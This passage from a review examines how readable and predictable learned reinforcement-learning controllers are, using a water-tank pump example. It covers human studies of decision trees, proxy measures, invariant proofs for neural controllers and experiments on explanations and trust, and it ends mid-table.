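After adjusting for how well people had predicted the car's behavior before reading, the tree group answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than the simplified-text group, and about 1.1 more than the paragraph group. On the confidence-weighted score, the tree group scored about 2.5 points higher than the simplified-text group, and the program group scored 1.4 points higher than the simplified-text group. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program.

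The advantage of trees and programs over simplified text was smaller among participants with little background in computer science, and only 46 participants reported any. Some participants without programming experience found the program confusing, and one called it "functionally useless". An engineer and an operator might therefore need the same pump rules in different formats.

The policy's format had no significant effect on trust, even though it changed how well people could predict the car. This is one of the few direct tests of whether people place more trust in a more readable policy, and it found no evidence that they do. The result is not conclusive, because participants spent about 18 minutes with a simulated car that could not hurt them. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that this lack of immersion may explain the result.

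The experiment also tested first impressions. Before predicting the car's actions, everyone watched a one-minute video in which it either reached a finish line or crashed into another car. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the car, measured with statements about, for example, whether using it would be pleasant, but their predictions were no less accurate. Similarly, an operator whose first night with a pump controller ends in a dry tank might come to dislike it but still understand its rules. The video also appeared to affect trust in one analysis, but the data did not meet an assumption of the statistical test, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

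A more recent study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), adds little to this evidence. It gave 50 people a tree that imitates a network playing the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. Participants worked out the tree's action in four states, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The appendix on the study charts the answers, times and ratings without stating the numbers. The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they did not compare the tree with the network or any other format.

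The four published questions also don't match the printed tree. They list values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree's first test is whether feature 13 is above 0.81, so it is unclear exactly what participants had to trace.

### Do human studies consistently favour trees?

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write that human-subject studies have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies, but neither of the two works they cite is a good source for a consistent experimental finding. One is a 2014 article by Alex Freitas whose title describes it as a position paper. The other is an earlier version of Lipton's essay, and Lipton's point about compact networks and deep trees partly contradicts the claim.

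Kohler and colleagues make a similar claim but support it differently. They cite three works from 2010 and 2011 as user studies showing that trees are easier to understand than models built on equations. These works concern classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather than controllers that act repeatedly. They also predate deep reinforcement learning, so they offer at best indirect evidence about learned policies. Kohler and colleagues note that survey authors want such beliefs tested with particular users and applications.

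The experiment by Silva and colleagues is therefore the most direct evidence here, though it had only 15 participants and used a simplified network. "Consistently" is too strong a word for this evidence. Tracing 4,996 parameters by hand is clearly impractical, but it is still unclear how much a tree helps when someone has to understand the whole policy, and whether it helps people who run infrastructure.

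### Measures that need no readers

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, researchers often measure the policy instead. The simplest proxies count its rules or a tree's leaves, which roughly indicates the effort of reading everything. For tracing, a common proxy is the average decision path length, the number of conditions that a reader must check for a typical decision. If a policy follows path i in a share pᵢ of its decisions and that path has dᵢ checks, then

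average path length = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

The tank controller needs one check when the water is below 2 m and two checks otherwise. If the water is below 2 m in 5% of decisions, the average number of checks is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.95. This average depends on both the rules and how often each situation occurs. A policy that needs few checks on average can still have a very long branch for a burst main, when an operator may most need to follow it.

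*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) applies these proxies to *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and must surface for air. NUDGE, an earlier system, controls the submarine with 16 rules containing 46 conditions and needs an average of 23.56 checks per decision. NEXUS, the researchers' own system, has 4 rules with 4 conditions and needs 3 checks.

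NEXUS has four short rules, paraphrased here. If oxygen is low or every diver is on board, the agent surfaces. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, it fights. Otherwise, if a diver is available, it rescues the diver. If none of these conditions applies, it fights.

However, NEXUS's rules choose only among surfacing, fighting and rescuing, while NUDGE's rules choose the submarine's movements and shots. In NEXUS, a separate neural network then carries out the chosen skill, so a reader of the rules can tell that the submarine will try to surface, but not which way it will steer around a shark. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that the counts of 4 rules and 3 checks leave out those networks, and they leave a test of human understanding to future work.

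The division might still be useful. A water company could write a rule for when to fill the tank and let a network adjust the pump's speed during filling. The operator would know the purpose of the network's actions, though not the actions themselves. But anyone who judged the entire controller by its number of rules would greatly overestimate how much of it they could read.

Kohler and colleagues use two proxies that also cover networks. They approximate the effort of tracing a policy by the seconds a computer needs to choose an action, and the effort of reading it in full by its size in bytes. They first rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that performs its operations one at a time. Otherwise, a network could seem simple because efficient software hides its arithmetic. In their tests, policies of very different sizes got nearly the same values before this rewriting.

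One rewritten policy, for a car that must climb out of a valley, calculates three sums from the car's position and speed and takes the action with the largest sum. It has only nine adjustable numbers, but a reader can't tell at a glance which action it will take. At a position of −0.5 and a speed of zero, the sums are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy takes the third action. A longer list of simple tests could be easier to trace than these three sums.

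The researchers trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate existing networks, and compared trees, networks and weighted sums. Trees were easier to read on the time measure, but on the size measure networks could come out ahead of trees with similar numbers of parameters. The best format varied by task. A small network offered the best balance between simplicity and performance for LunarLander, and a tree did for the video game *Pong*. None of the small policies could solve *Seaquest*, whose state had 180 numbers.

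Computer time and file size reflect some differences between policies, but not others that matter to people. If an engineer renames "F13" in a program to "water_level_in_metres", the policy becomes easier to read, but the file grows and computer time stays the same. Ringer and Tokic, who count a tree's leaves, acknowledge a similar limit, since a larger tree with clear attributes could be more readable than a smaller one.

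### Where rules stop being readable

Trees often grow larger than their tasks require. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves and found that even a tree for cart-pole kept growing well past the size it needed. Their pruning method cut a cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. Some tests in a large tree also have no effect, but readers have to work through them to find that out. In a tree for *Pong* that Emunds and colleagues reprint, one test compares two positions of the ball and then sends the controller right whatever the answer.

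A printed tree may also leave out most of the policy. Qian and colleagues cut their diagrams to three levels to make them legible, but tested the performance of the full trees. The short LunarLander tree therefore shows a reader the general approach, but the reader can't be certain of the action in every state.

Even a short list of rules can be hard to follow, because several may apply at once. Two of NUDGE's 16 *Seaquest* rules have the same conditions. If a visible enemy is close and at the submarine's depth, one rule recommends going up and the other down. If the submarine is also facing the enemy, a third rule recommends firing. Each rule is easy to understand, but the printed list does not show which one determines the action.

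Emunds and colleagues avoid such conflicts in the main version of NEXUS by fixing the order of the rules, so that only one can apply. A second version has even fewer rules (two, with an average of 2.5 checks) but allows several skills at once and leaves the choice between them to a neural network. It scores better on the proxies, even though a reader can predict less from its rules.

Such conflicts can also arise in infrastructure. Suppose an engineer adds two rules to the tank controller, one that stops the pump when electricity is expensive and one that starts it when a fire hydrant opens. The controller now has four short rules, but if a hydrant opens while electricity is expensive, the operator needs to know which rule takes priority. With twenty such additions, the operator would have to check the whole list for conflicts to trace an action.

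Readability also depends on whether the inputs mean anything to people. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, a neural network first turns the screen into 16 numbered features. In one example, the tree starts with feature 13, whose value of 6.81 is above the threshold of 0.81. Features 7 and 11 are then below their thresholds, so the tree chooses action 7. A reader can follow these three comparisons but can't tell what feature 13 represents or estimate it by looking at the game. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put this path into words, it only repeated that feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs.

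The same researchers' LunarLander tree is much easier to interpret because its inputs are physical quantities. In one example, it checks the spacecraft's vertical speed, then how fast it is rotating, then its vertical speed again, and fires the main engine. A reader can see that the engine fires because the spacecraft is falling too fast. But named inputs alone don't make a tree easy to interpret. The *Pong* tree uses names such as the player's height and the ball's horizontal position, but one of its tests subtracts the second from the first, and the result has no obvious meaning in the game.

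Most inputs to a water tank's controller are plain, such as the level in metres and the hour of the day, but a modern controller might also use a demand forecast from a neural network. An operator could easily read a rule that starts the pump when predicted demand exceeds 40 cubic metres an hour, but couldn't work out whether the pump would start tonight without the network's forecast.

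## Predicting behaviour over long periods

An operator who works out a pump's next action learns little about what the pump will do over the coming week. Each action changes the water level, and the next action depends on the new level, so predicting far ahead requires predicting levels and actions in turn. A prediction's horizon is the length of time or the number of decisions it covers.

### How errors accumulate

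Suppose an observer predicts each action correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of predicting H actions in a row is then pᴴ. An observer who is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of predicting 100 actions in a row. For an observer who is right 95% of the time, the chance is 0.6%. A pump controller that acts once an hour takes 100 actions in about four days.

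In practice, errors are seldom independent. People tend to go wrong only in particular situations, because one part of their mental model is mistaken. The tank controller, for example, starts the pump when the level is below 2 m and stops it when the level is above 4 m. Suppose it reads the level once an hour, and the level rises by 0.5 m an hour with the pump on and falls by 0.25 m an hour with it off. If the pump starts at 1.75 m, it runs for five hours, stops at 4.25 m and stays off for ten hours.

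An operator might wrongly remember that the pump stops above 3.5 m. If the operator sees the level gauge before every prediction, this error causes one mistake per 15-hour cycle, at 3.75 m on the way up, so 93% of predictions are right. The formula gives a 36% chance of predicting a whole cycle correctly, but the real chance is zero because every cycle includes the mistake. Right after the mistake, the operator is certain to predict the next 14 actions correctly, but the formula gives a 38% chance.

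Without the gauge, the same small mistake causes far more wrong predictions. After four hours, the operator imagines a falling level while the real tank is still filling. The imagined tank starts its next cycle after 12 hours and the real one after 15. From then on, the operator applies nearly correct rules to an incorrect estimate of the water level. Over 60 hours, they predict the pump correctly in 34, or 57%. Someone who knew only that the pump runs a third of the time, and randomly guessed "on" that often, would be right 56% of the time on average.

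Most tests of prediction resemble the version with the gauge. Iyer and colleagues, for example, showed people the current screen before asking them to predict Pac-Man's next move. A good score on such a test does not mean that someone could predict what the controller will be doing tomorrow evening.

### Limits instead of sequences

Fortunately, operators seldom need the exact sequence. The tank's operator mainly wants to know that the tank will neither run dry nor overflow. If the controller reacted the instant the level crossed a threshold, the water would rise from 2 m to 4 m in four hours and fall back in eight, a 12-hour cycle. Hourly checks let the level overshoot and stretch the cycle to 15 hours. But the level always stays between 1.75 m and 4.5 m, as three cases show. Suppose the level is somewhere in that range when the controller checks it:

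- Below 2 m, the pump runs for the next hour, and the level ends between 2.25 m and 2.5 m.
- Above 4 m, the pump is off for the next hour, and the level ends between 3.75 m and 4.25 m.
- From 2 m to 4 m, the pump stays as it was. The level ends no higher than 4.5 m if the pump is on and no lower than 1.75 m if it is off.

In every case, a level that starts in the range is still there an hour later, so the same argument applies to every later hour and the three cases are enough for any length of time. This is a proof by induction, and the property it establishes, which holds at every moment, is called an invariant. The operator with the wrong threshold would calculate limits of 1.75 m and 4 m. Someone who predicts the pump's actions barely better than chance can therefore still predict exactly how low the water will get.

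The invariant depends on the tank and the town as well as on the rules. At the rates above, the pump supplies 0.75 m of water an hour and the town uses 0.25 m. If demand varied unpredictably between zero and 0.75 m an hour, nobody could predict when the pump would switch, but the level would still stay between 1.25 m and 4.75 m, by the same three cases. Once demand exceeds 0.75 m an hour, the level falls even with the pump on and the lower limit no longer holds, so an operator who knows the invariant also knows to watch for demand above that rate.

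### Simple rules that are hard to predict

Short rules do not guarantee a good invariant, because sets of rules can interact. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) describes a system in which several tanks share a water source that can fill only one at a time. Each tank has one threshold to start filling and another to stop.

Suppose three tanks with the rates above all reach 1.75 m at the same check. The first takes five hours to fill, and by then the second has fallen to 0.5 m. Filling the second takes another eight hours, but the third runs dry seven hours after the check. This happens even though the source supplies exactly as much water as the three towns use and an operator could recite every rule. The failure comes from the timing, which is not covered by any single tank's rules.

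In the 2021 paper, the controller also relies on water levels that a machine-learning system estimates with random errors. The paper therefore defines safety over a fixed number of time steps and analyses the probability of staying safe for that long. This is a weaker assurance than an invariant, because a small chance of failure in one month can become a large one over ten years.

A single rule can also be unpredictable without any interaction. The logistic map, a simplified model of an animal population, calculates each year's value from the last:

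next x = 4x(1 − x)

A starting value of 0.300 gives 0.840, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022 as the first four results. A starting value of 0.301 gives nearly the same results: 0.842, 0.533, 0.996 and 0.018. After ten steps, however, the first sequence has reached 0.04 and the second 0.62. This behaviour is called chaos. The rule involves no randomness, but tiny differences in the starting value grow until they dominate the result. An observer who measured x to two decimal places could not predict it ten steps ahead, despite knowing the rule perfectly.

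Yet the logistic map also has an invariant. If x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, so the next value is also between 0 and 1. Being able to read a rule easily is different from being able to predict its results far ahead, and both are different from knowing what limits on those results to rely on.

### Invariants for neural controllers

The simplest way to give a learned policy an invariant is to restrict it. The three cases for the tank did not depend on what the pump did between 2 m and 4 m. A neural network could control the pump throughout that range, for instance to avoid expensive electricity, and the level would still stay between 1.75 m and 4.5 m as long as two fixed rules took over outside that range.

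*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) automates this idea and tests it on a water tank that must never run dry or overflow, with a switch that must stay in each position for at least three time steps. A program took less than a second to build a "shield" from these requirements, which replaces any action that would break them. Learning algorithms found an optimal policy both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it. The algorithms were older forms of reinforcement learning, and the tank was a small simulation.

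Some safeguards for learned controllers don't give fixed limits. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025), which also concerns pumps and tanks, measures a learned controller's risk against that of a trusted traditional one, using a preset parameter to set how strict the comparison is. An operator then knows roughly how the new controller compares with the old one, but still needs to know how far the old one lets the water level drop.

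Researchers can also prove an invariant for the network itself. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) split the proof into two parts. First, they find a condition on the network's output and prove by induction that the whole system stays safe if the network meets it. They write this proof in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Then they use a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check that the network meets the condition for every permitted input.

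One of their examples is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind. A sensor reports the position with an error of up to 0.25 units, and the wind changes by at most 1 unit. The network receives the current and previous readings and adjusts the velocity. If it always changed the velocity by

previous reading − 2 × current reading

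it would cancel the car's drift apart from the effects of sensor errors and changes in the wind. The condition requires the network to stay within 1.25 units of this ideal whenever both readings are within 3.25 units of the centre. The car's next distance from the centre is then less than the sum of everything that can go wrong:

1.25 (network) + 1 (wind) + 0.25 (previous sensor error) + 2 × 0.25 (current sensor error) = 3

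A car within 3 units of the centre produces a reading within 3.25, so the condition applies again at the next step, and the car never leaves the road. A person can reach this conclusion without knowing how the network calculates its adjustments.

The second example, a case study in *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), is a device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose every 12 hours. The condition is that the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would add must not exceed a safe maximum. Each dose peaks before the next is given, so what remains of earlier doses can only decline. The concentration therefore never exceeds the maximum, however many doses are given.

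The dosing network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, with 9,089 weights and biases in total. This is nearly twice as many as in the LunarLander network, which would take a person over 13 hours to trace. A controller can therefore have a property that holds indefinitely even when it is practically impossible for a person to read.

However, the invariant rules out only overdoses, not ineffective treatment, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. They trained it on simulated doses from a rule-based controller and left a version trained by reinforcement learning to future work. Their proof also treats the body as a single well-mixed volume and assumes the solver's answer is correct, so a bug in the solver could invalidate it.

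The size of network the method can handle is harder to determine. Sirman and colleagues cite 68 million nodes for the solver, but this refers to checking a network by itself, and their own network has only 192 hidden units. The method also needs someone to find a suitable condition, which had to be linear here, and some systems have none. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact checks can be difficult to scale to deeper networks and to systems with many variables.

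A 2023 paper, *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, examines a network trained by reinforcement learning. The network steers a simulated robot around two obstacles and has two hidden layers of 128 units. A network of this type behaves like a linear formula within each of many regions of its input, so a program can examine it region by region. This one has 1,002 regions, although its input is only two coordinates. The largest decision trees in Ringer and Tokic's experiments have about as many leaves.

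Most automatic tools that verify a network together with its surroundings calculate every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on, instead of searching for an invariant. Each calculation is approximate, so errors build up, much as they do for a human observer. According to Daggitt and colleagues, such proofs rarely cover more than a few hundred steps. For a pump controller that acts every 15 minutes, 300 steps would be about three days. Work from September 2026, such as *Closing the Loop*, still defines safety over a fixed number of steps.

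Other researchers help with the proof by training a second network as a certificate, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones in a way that a solver can check. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes training the certificate on samples of the system's behaviour and having the solver check it against the full model. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves part of the check to when the controller is running, and covers only the states the controller could reach in the near future. That could warn an operator about the next few hours, but it would not be enough for a regulator deciding whether to permit the controller for years.

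### Whether predictability increases trust

These proofs establish what a controller will do, but not whether people trust it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers the theory that connects the two most directly. It argues that people can trust an AI system only if its decisions put them at risk, and that the purpose of trust is to anticipate the effects of those decisions. In this theory, to trust a system is always to trust it to keep a particular "contract", such as being correct or not discriminating.

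They illustrate this with two systems that are each right half the time. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes most of them on certain kinds of cases, which an explanation identifies. Although the second is no more accurate, a user can reasonably trust it on the cases it handles well. On this view, a loan officer needs only to recognise when a credit score is likely to be wrong, not to predict every score. A guaranteed water level would fit the theory well, since it is an explicit contract that an operator can check without predicting what the pump will do.

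*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) tested a related idea with 30 people, most of them postgraduate students. They defended cities from falling missiles in a video game. A software agent aimed the gun, but only the player could fire, and the player could take over the aiming at any time. The agents followed scripts and did not learn. In simulations without a player, two of them hit about 70% of missiles and two hit about 30%. In each pair, one agent always missed in the same direction, for example above and to the right, while the other missed at random. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. Players spent three 90-second rounds with each agent and rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11 after every round.

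| Agent | Trust rating | Seconds per round that the player aimed | Missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.61 | 1.0 | 98% |
| More accurate, consistent errors | 7.82 | 5.3 | 82% |
| More accurate, random errors | 6.28 | 10.6 | 72% |
| Less accurate, consistent errors | 2.16 | 24.2 | 60% |
| Less accurate, random errors | 2.17 | 27.7 | 58% |

Consistent errors increased trust by about 1.5 points for the more accurate agents and made no difference for the less accurate ones. This fits the older experiments in Lee and See's review, where people coped with a constant error once they knew about it. But players gave very low ratings to an agent that usually missed, however regular its misses were. They destroyed more missiles on their own (64%) than with either of the less accurate agents.

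The agents in each pair were equally accurate only when they worked alone. In the more accurate pair, the agent that made consistent errors destroyed more missiles with a player than the agent that made random ones, presumably because a steady offset is easier to correct. Players may therefore have trusted it for its better results rather than its predictability. In practice, predictability improves results, since an operator who knows how a controller errs can prevent some of the damage.

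A more recent experiment tested Jacovi and colleagues' theory by telling some people where a system would go wrong. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the flanker task, a standard psychology test in which people identify a letter surrounded by distracting ones. The 24 participants, all employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, watched what they believed was a machine-learning algorithm identify the letters S and H. It was right 60% of the time in some blocks of trials and 90% in others. In half of the blocks it was better at one letter than the other. For example, it might average 60% by getting about 80% of the S's and 40% of the H's right. The researchers told half of the participants in advance which letter it handled better. They recorded everyone's brain activity and asked for trust ratings from 1 to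 5 after each block.

Trust ratings were higher for the blocks with 90% accuracy. The advance information changed neither the ratings nor the brain's responses to errors. Stites and colleagues conclude that people form expectations by watching a system, not by reading a description of it, and that the results do not support the theory.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. In the uneven 60% blocks, participants trusted the algorithm more on its better letter whether or not they had been told about it. They had evidently learned the pattern by watching 160 trials, which is the kind of learning the theory describes, so being told in advance added little. The researchers also analysed the ratings for even and uneven blocks separately, so the study does not show whether people trust a system with a learnable pattern more overall than an equally accurate one without it. With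 12 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect.

A more basic problem is that participants made no decisions based on the algorithm's answers and lost nothing when it was wrong. Jacovi and colleagues had warned in 2020 that asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task does not measure trust, because nothing is at risk. By the theory's own standards, the experiment therefore hardly tested it. The result still suggests that a sentence in a manual, such as "this controller is less reliable in August", may have little effect on an operator who has already watched the controller for several summers. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that people need to observe a system's behaviour to trust it, and that being able to interpret it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

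### When the policy changes

An operator's experience of a controller is a good guide to its behaviour only while the policy stays the same. A water company might update its pump controller after a new housing estate raises demand. If the controller uses written rules, an engineer can raise the lower threshold from 2 m to 2.2 m, and anyone can recalculate the lowest water level as 1.95 m. If the controller is a neural network, retraining can alter thousands of weights and change its actions in states unrelated to the housing estate. The operator's old predictions may then fail without warning.

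In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. Unlike the missile and letter experiments, theirs used policies trained by reinforcement learning. A simulated agent moved around a grid, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and every step. The analysis covered 280 people recruited online. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed a new policy, choosing whichever of six pre-trained policies best matched their corrections.

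Three groups then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and automatically received the new policy. For that group, the new policy was better on the corrected board in 74% of cases, but better on average across 18 boards in only 65%.

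Seeing the same board again misled people. When an update had made the agent worse overall, only 42.0% of their choices were correct, below the 50% expected by chance. With the most contrasting board, 72.7% were correct. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking operators whether a demonstration was helpful would not reveal which kind helps them.

At the end, participants could earn a bonus from one more game, and chose whether to play it themselves or leave it to the agent. The group that saw contrasting boards delegated most often, but the difference was statistically clear only in comparison with the group that saw random boards. In the contrasting-boards group, participants who delegated had better agents than those who did not, which is a sign of calibrated trust. The other groups showed no such difference.

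A water company could compare old and new pump policies in the same way, on the simulated day where they differ most. Finding that day requires a simulation and an agreed score, and a comparison on one day cannot show that the new policy is safe on other days. An invariant would help because Daggitt and colleagues' induction applies to any network that meets the condition. After retraining, the solver would only have to check the new network against that condition. The operator could not predict the new pump schedule but could still rely on the same limits, as long as the higher demand still fitted the proof's assumptions.

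The experiments cover far shorter periods than the proofs. The policy-update study typically took 25 minutes, the missile game about an hour, and the letter task up to three hours, which is a fifth of one tank cycle. Solomon and colleagues leave studies of trust over extended interaction to future work. An operator in a control room would see the same controller through night shifts, burst mains and dry summers, and might gain or lose trust in it for reasons that do not arise within a few hours.

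## Explanations and trust

A newly installed learned policy has no track record, and an operator would gain little from reading its thousands of weights. Researchers have therefore written programs that explain such a policy, or one of its decisions, in a form people can follow. They hope operators will then trust the policy when it deserves trust. Most tests of this idea used video games or simulations, with students or people recruited online, and some did not involve reinforcement learning.

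### Six kinds of explanation

A saliency map shades the parts of the input that most affected one decision. One way to make such a map is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's estimate for the chosen action and works backwards to the inputs, dividing that number at each layer among the units that contributed to it. A player sees a heat map over the game screen. A tank operator might see the electricity price brightly shaded and recent demand left dark. The operator would learn that the price mattered, but not what the pump would have done at a different price.

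Reward decomposition shows which goal an action serves. Engineers divide the reward into named parts before training, and the network learns a separate estimate for each part. For the tank, the parts could be electricity costs and the dry-tank penalty. Suppose the estimates for pumping now are −40 for electricity and −5 for the penalty, and the estimates for waiting are −25 and −60. Pumping has the better total (−45 against −85). An operator who sees the four numbers as bars can tell that the pump is running to avoid an empty tank, despite the higher electricity cost.

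A counterfactual state is a slightly altered version of the current state in which the agent would act differently. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) produce such states for video games with an image-editing technique that can, for example, turn horses into zebras. They run the agent, sort the screens by the action it chose, and train a generator network to turn screens from one group into screens from another. The generator learns to produce screens that look real, that a second network assigns to the new action, and that can be turned back into the originals. In one example, Pac-Man avoids the shortest path to a pill. In the altered screen, a ghost has disappeared and Pac-Man takes that path, which suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

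A summary shows how the agent acts at important moments, when the choice of action makes a large difference. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, calculate this from the network's own estimates:

importance = (highest estimate for any action) − (average estimate over all actions)

Suppose the tank is at 1.6 m just before the morning peak, and the network's estimates are −50 for pumping and −450 for waiting. The average is −250, so the importance is 200. At 3 m on a quiet night, the estimates might be −50 and −52, so the importance is 1. A summary would show the pump before the morning peak and skip the quiet night. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm for making such summaries, also skips moments that closely resemble ones already in the summary.

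People who already know one policy may need to learn only how a new one differs from it. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a decision tree in which some leaves give an action and others refer the reader to a policy they know. A tree for the tank might have one leaf for expensive afternoons, when the pump waits until the level reaches 1.5 m, and label everything else "same as the old rules".

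A language model can also put an explanation into words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first distil the agent's policy into a decision tree, a simpler policy trained to imitate it. The tree learns from the agent's choices both in states that the agent reaches and in states that the tree reaches when it is in control. To explain an action, a program follows the tree's branch for the current state and gives the tests along it to a language model, together with a description of the task and a few examples. The language model then writes a short explanation for the user in everyday language.

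### A good policy and a bad one

An explanation should raise trust in a good policy and lower it in a bad one. Suppose people rate their trust in two pump policies from 1 to 5. One keeps the tank safely filled, and the other will let it run dry in August. These ratings are invented:

| What people receive | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Explanation A | 4.3 | 4.2 |
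| Explanation B | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Explanation A raises trust in both policies equally, so it doesn't help people tell them apart. Explanation B widens the gap in trust between the policies from 0.1 to 1.4 points. Researchers who tested only the good policy would find that A raised trust by 0.8 points and B by 0.5, and would recommend A.

The test also works when people choose between policies or take over from one. If a single system is sometimes wrong, explanations should help people accept its good decisions and reject its bad ones.

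### Experiments without a bad policy

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), 18 people watched three learned agents play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in a board while avoiding enemies. One group saw only the game. The other also saw a graph, with a short text interpreting it, of how wrong the network's estimate of its future points was and how much the network's representation of the current screen differed from that of the nearest screen in training. Coloured borders showed whether the agent would still score at least 75% of its usual points after a small change to the board.

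The explanation group rated its trust at 3.32 out of 5 on average, against 2.60 for the other group. The abstract calls this difference statistically significant, but the results section reports p = 0.058 and calls the difference not significant. That p-value also matches a one-sided test, which checks only for higher trust in the explanation group. A two-sided test would give about 0.12.

Two of the questionnaire's eight trust statements concern the interface rather than the agent. So do all four statements about acceptance, where the difference was significant (4.02 against 2.67, p = 0.03). The higher acceptance may therefore reflect the display rather than the agent. People were only slightly better at predicting how well the agents would do.

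Higher trust may not have been the right outcome. Druce and colleagues had noticed that their agent played well only on boards almost identical to those in training, and that it played much worse when a single enemy was removed. They built the display partly because an onlooker could mistake the agent's habits for clever tactics. Someone who fully understood how badly the agent handled small changes might well have trusted it less. Without a second agent that handled such changes better, the experiment can't show whether the explanations informed people or just reassured them.

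*Why?* (Mishra, Soni et al., 2022) compared interactive charts with long text explanations of a simulated taxi's decisions. Ten graduate students asked why the taxi took one action and not another. They rated the charts higher for both trust and understanding, and some gave up on the text. However, the taxi's policy was optimal, so trusting it more was always correct. The experiment therefore does not show whether the charts would help people recognize a bad policy.

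### Experiments with better and worse agents

Huang and colleagues trained two networks to steer a simulated car past slower traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The cars crashed at similar rates, once every 700 and 640 time steps respectively, but the less trained car failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Each of the 60 participants, recruited online, learned about both cars from either ten critical states, a minute of ordinary driving, or moments chosen at random. They then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control.

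People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse car than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

Seeing the critical states widened the gap in people's reliance on the two cars, as the test requires, but it also made them less likely than the other two groups to take over from either car. Relying more on the worse car might have been reasonable, because it crashed only slightly more often than the better one.

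In a separate experiment with 72 people, the same researchers assembled sets of critical moments from the game Pong and planted an error in some sets. People trusted the policy much less and were less willing to use it if a set showed the paddle making the wrong move, but their ratings did not fall if a set left out an important kind of moment. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set would still have taken over in situations like the ones they had just seen the paddle handle correctly.

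In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested summaries and saliency maps together. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: the normal score, points only for eating power pills, and the normal score with a penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants watched short clips around five moments from each agent's games. Some saw typical moments and others saw important ones chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and half of each group also saw saliency maps. The participants described each agent's strategy, then chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf.

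Without saliency maps, people who saw important moments chose the better agent significantly more often than people who saw typical ones. Adding the maps to important moments seemed to help people describe the agents' strategies, but not choose between agents. Adding them to typical moments seemed to help people choose. Neither effect was statistically significant. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers, and one didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that focused on a small area. The lack of a clear benefit is consistent with the earlier Pac-Man experiment at the University of Pittsburgh, where shaded maps barely improved predictions.

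The choice of moments mattered more than the shading. Other experiments had similar results. In Solomon and colleagues' study of policy updates, people recognised harmful updates best on the board where the old and new policies differed most. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir, in which people picked the better of two learned policies more effectively from a summary of where the policies disagreed than from two complete summaries.

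### Better understanding, same choice

In a study by Huber, Demmler and colleagues, counterfactual states improved people's understanding of agents but not their choice of agent. The study again used three Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward. Participants saw five important moments per agent, and two of the three groups could move a slider under each moment to turn it into a counterfactual. Participants scored a point each time they correctly identified the object that mattered most to an agent, such as ghosts or power pills.

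| Group | People analysed | Understanding (out of 3) | Counterfactuals that produced the intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | none shown |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 | 20–28% |
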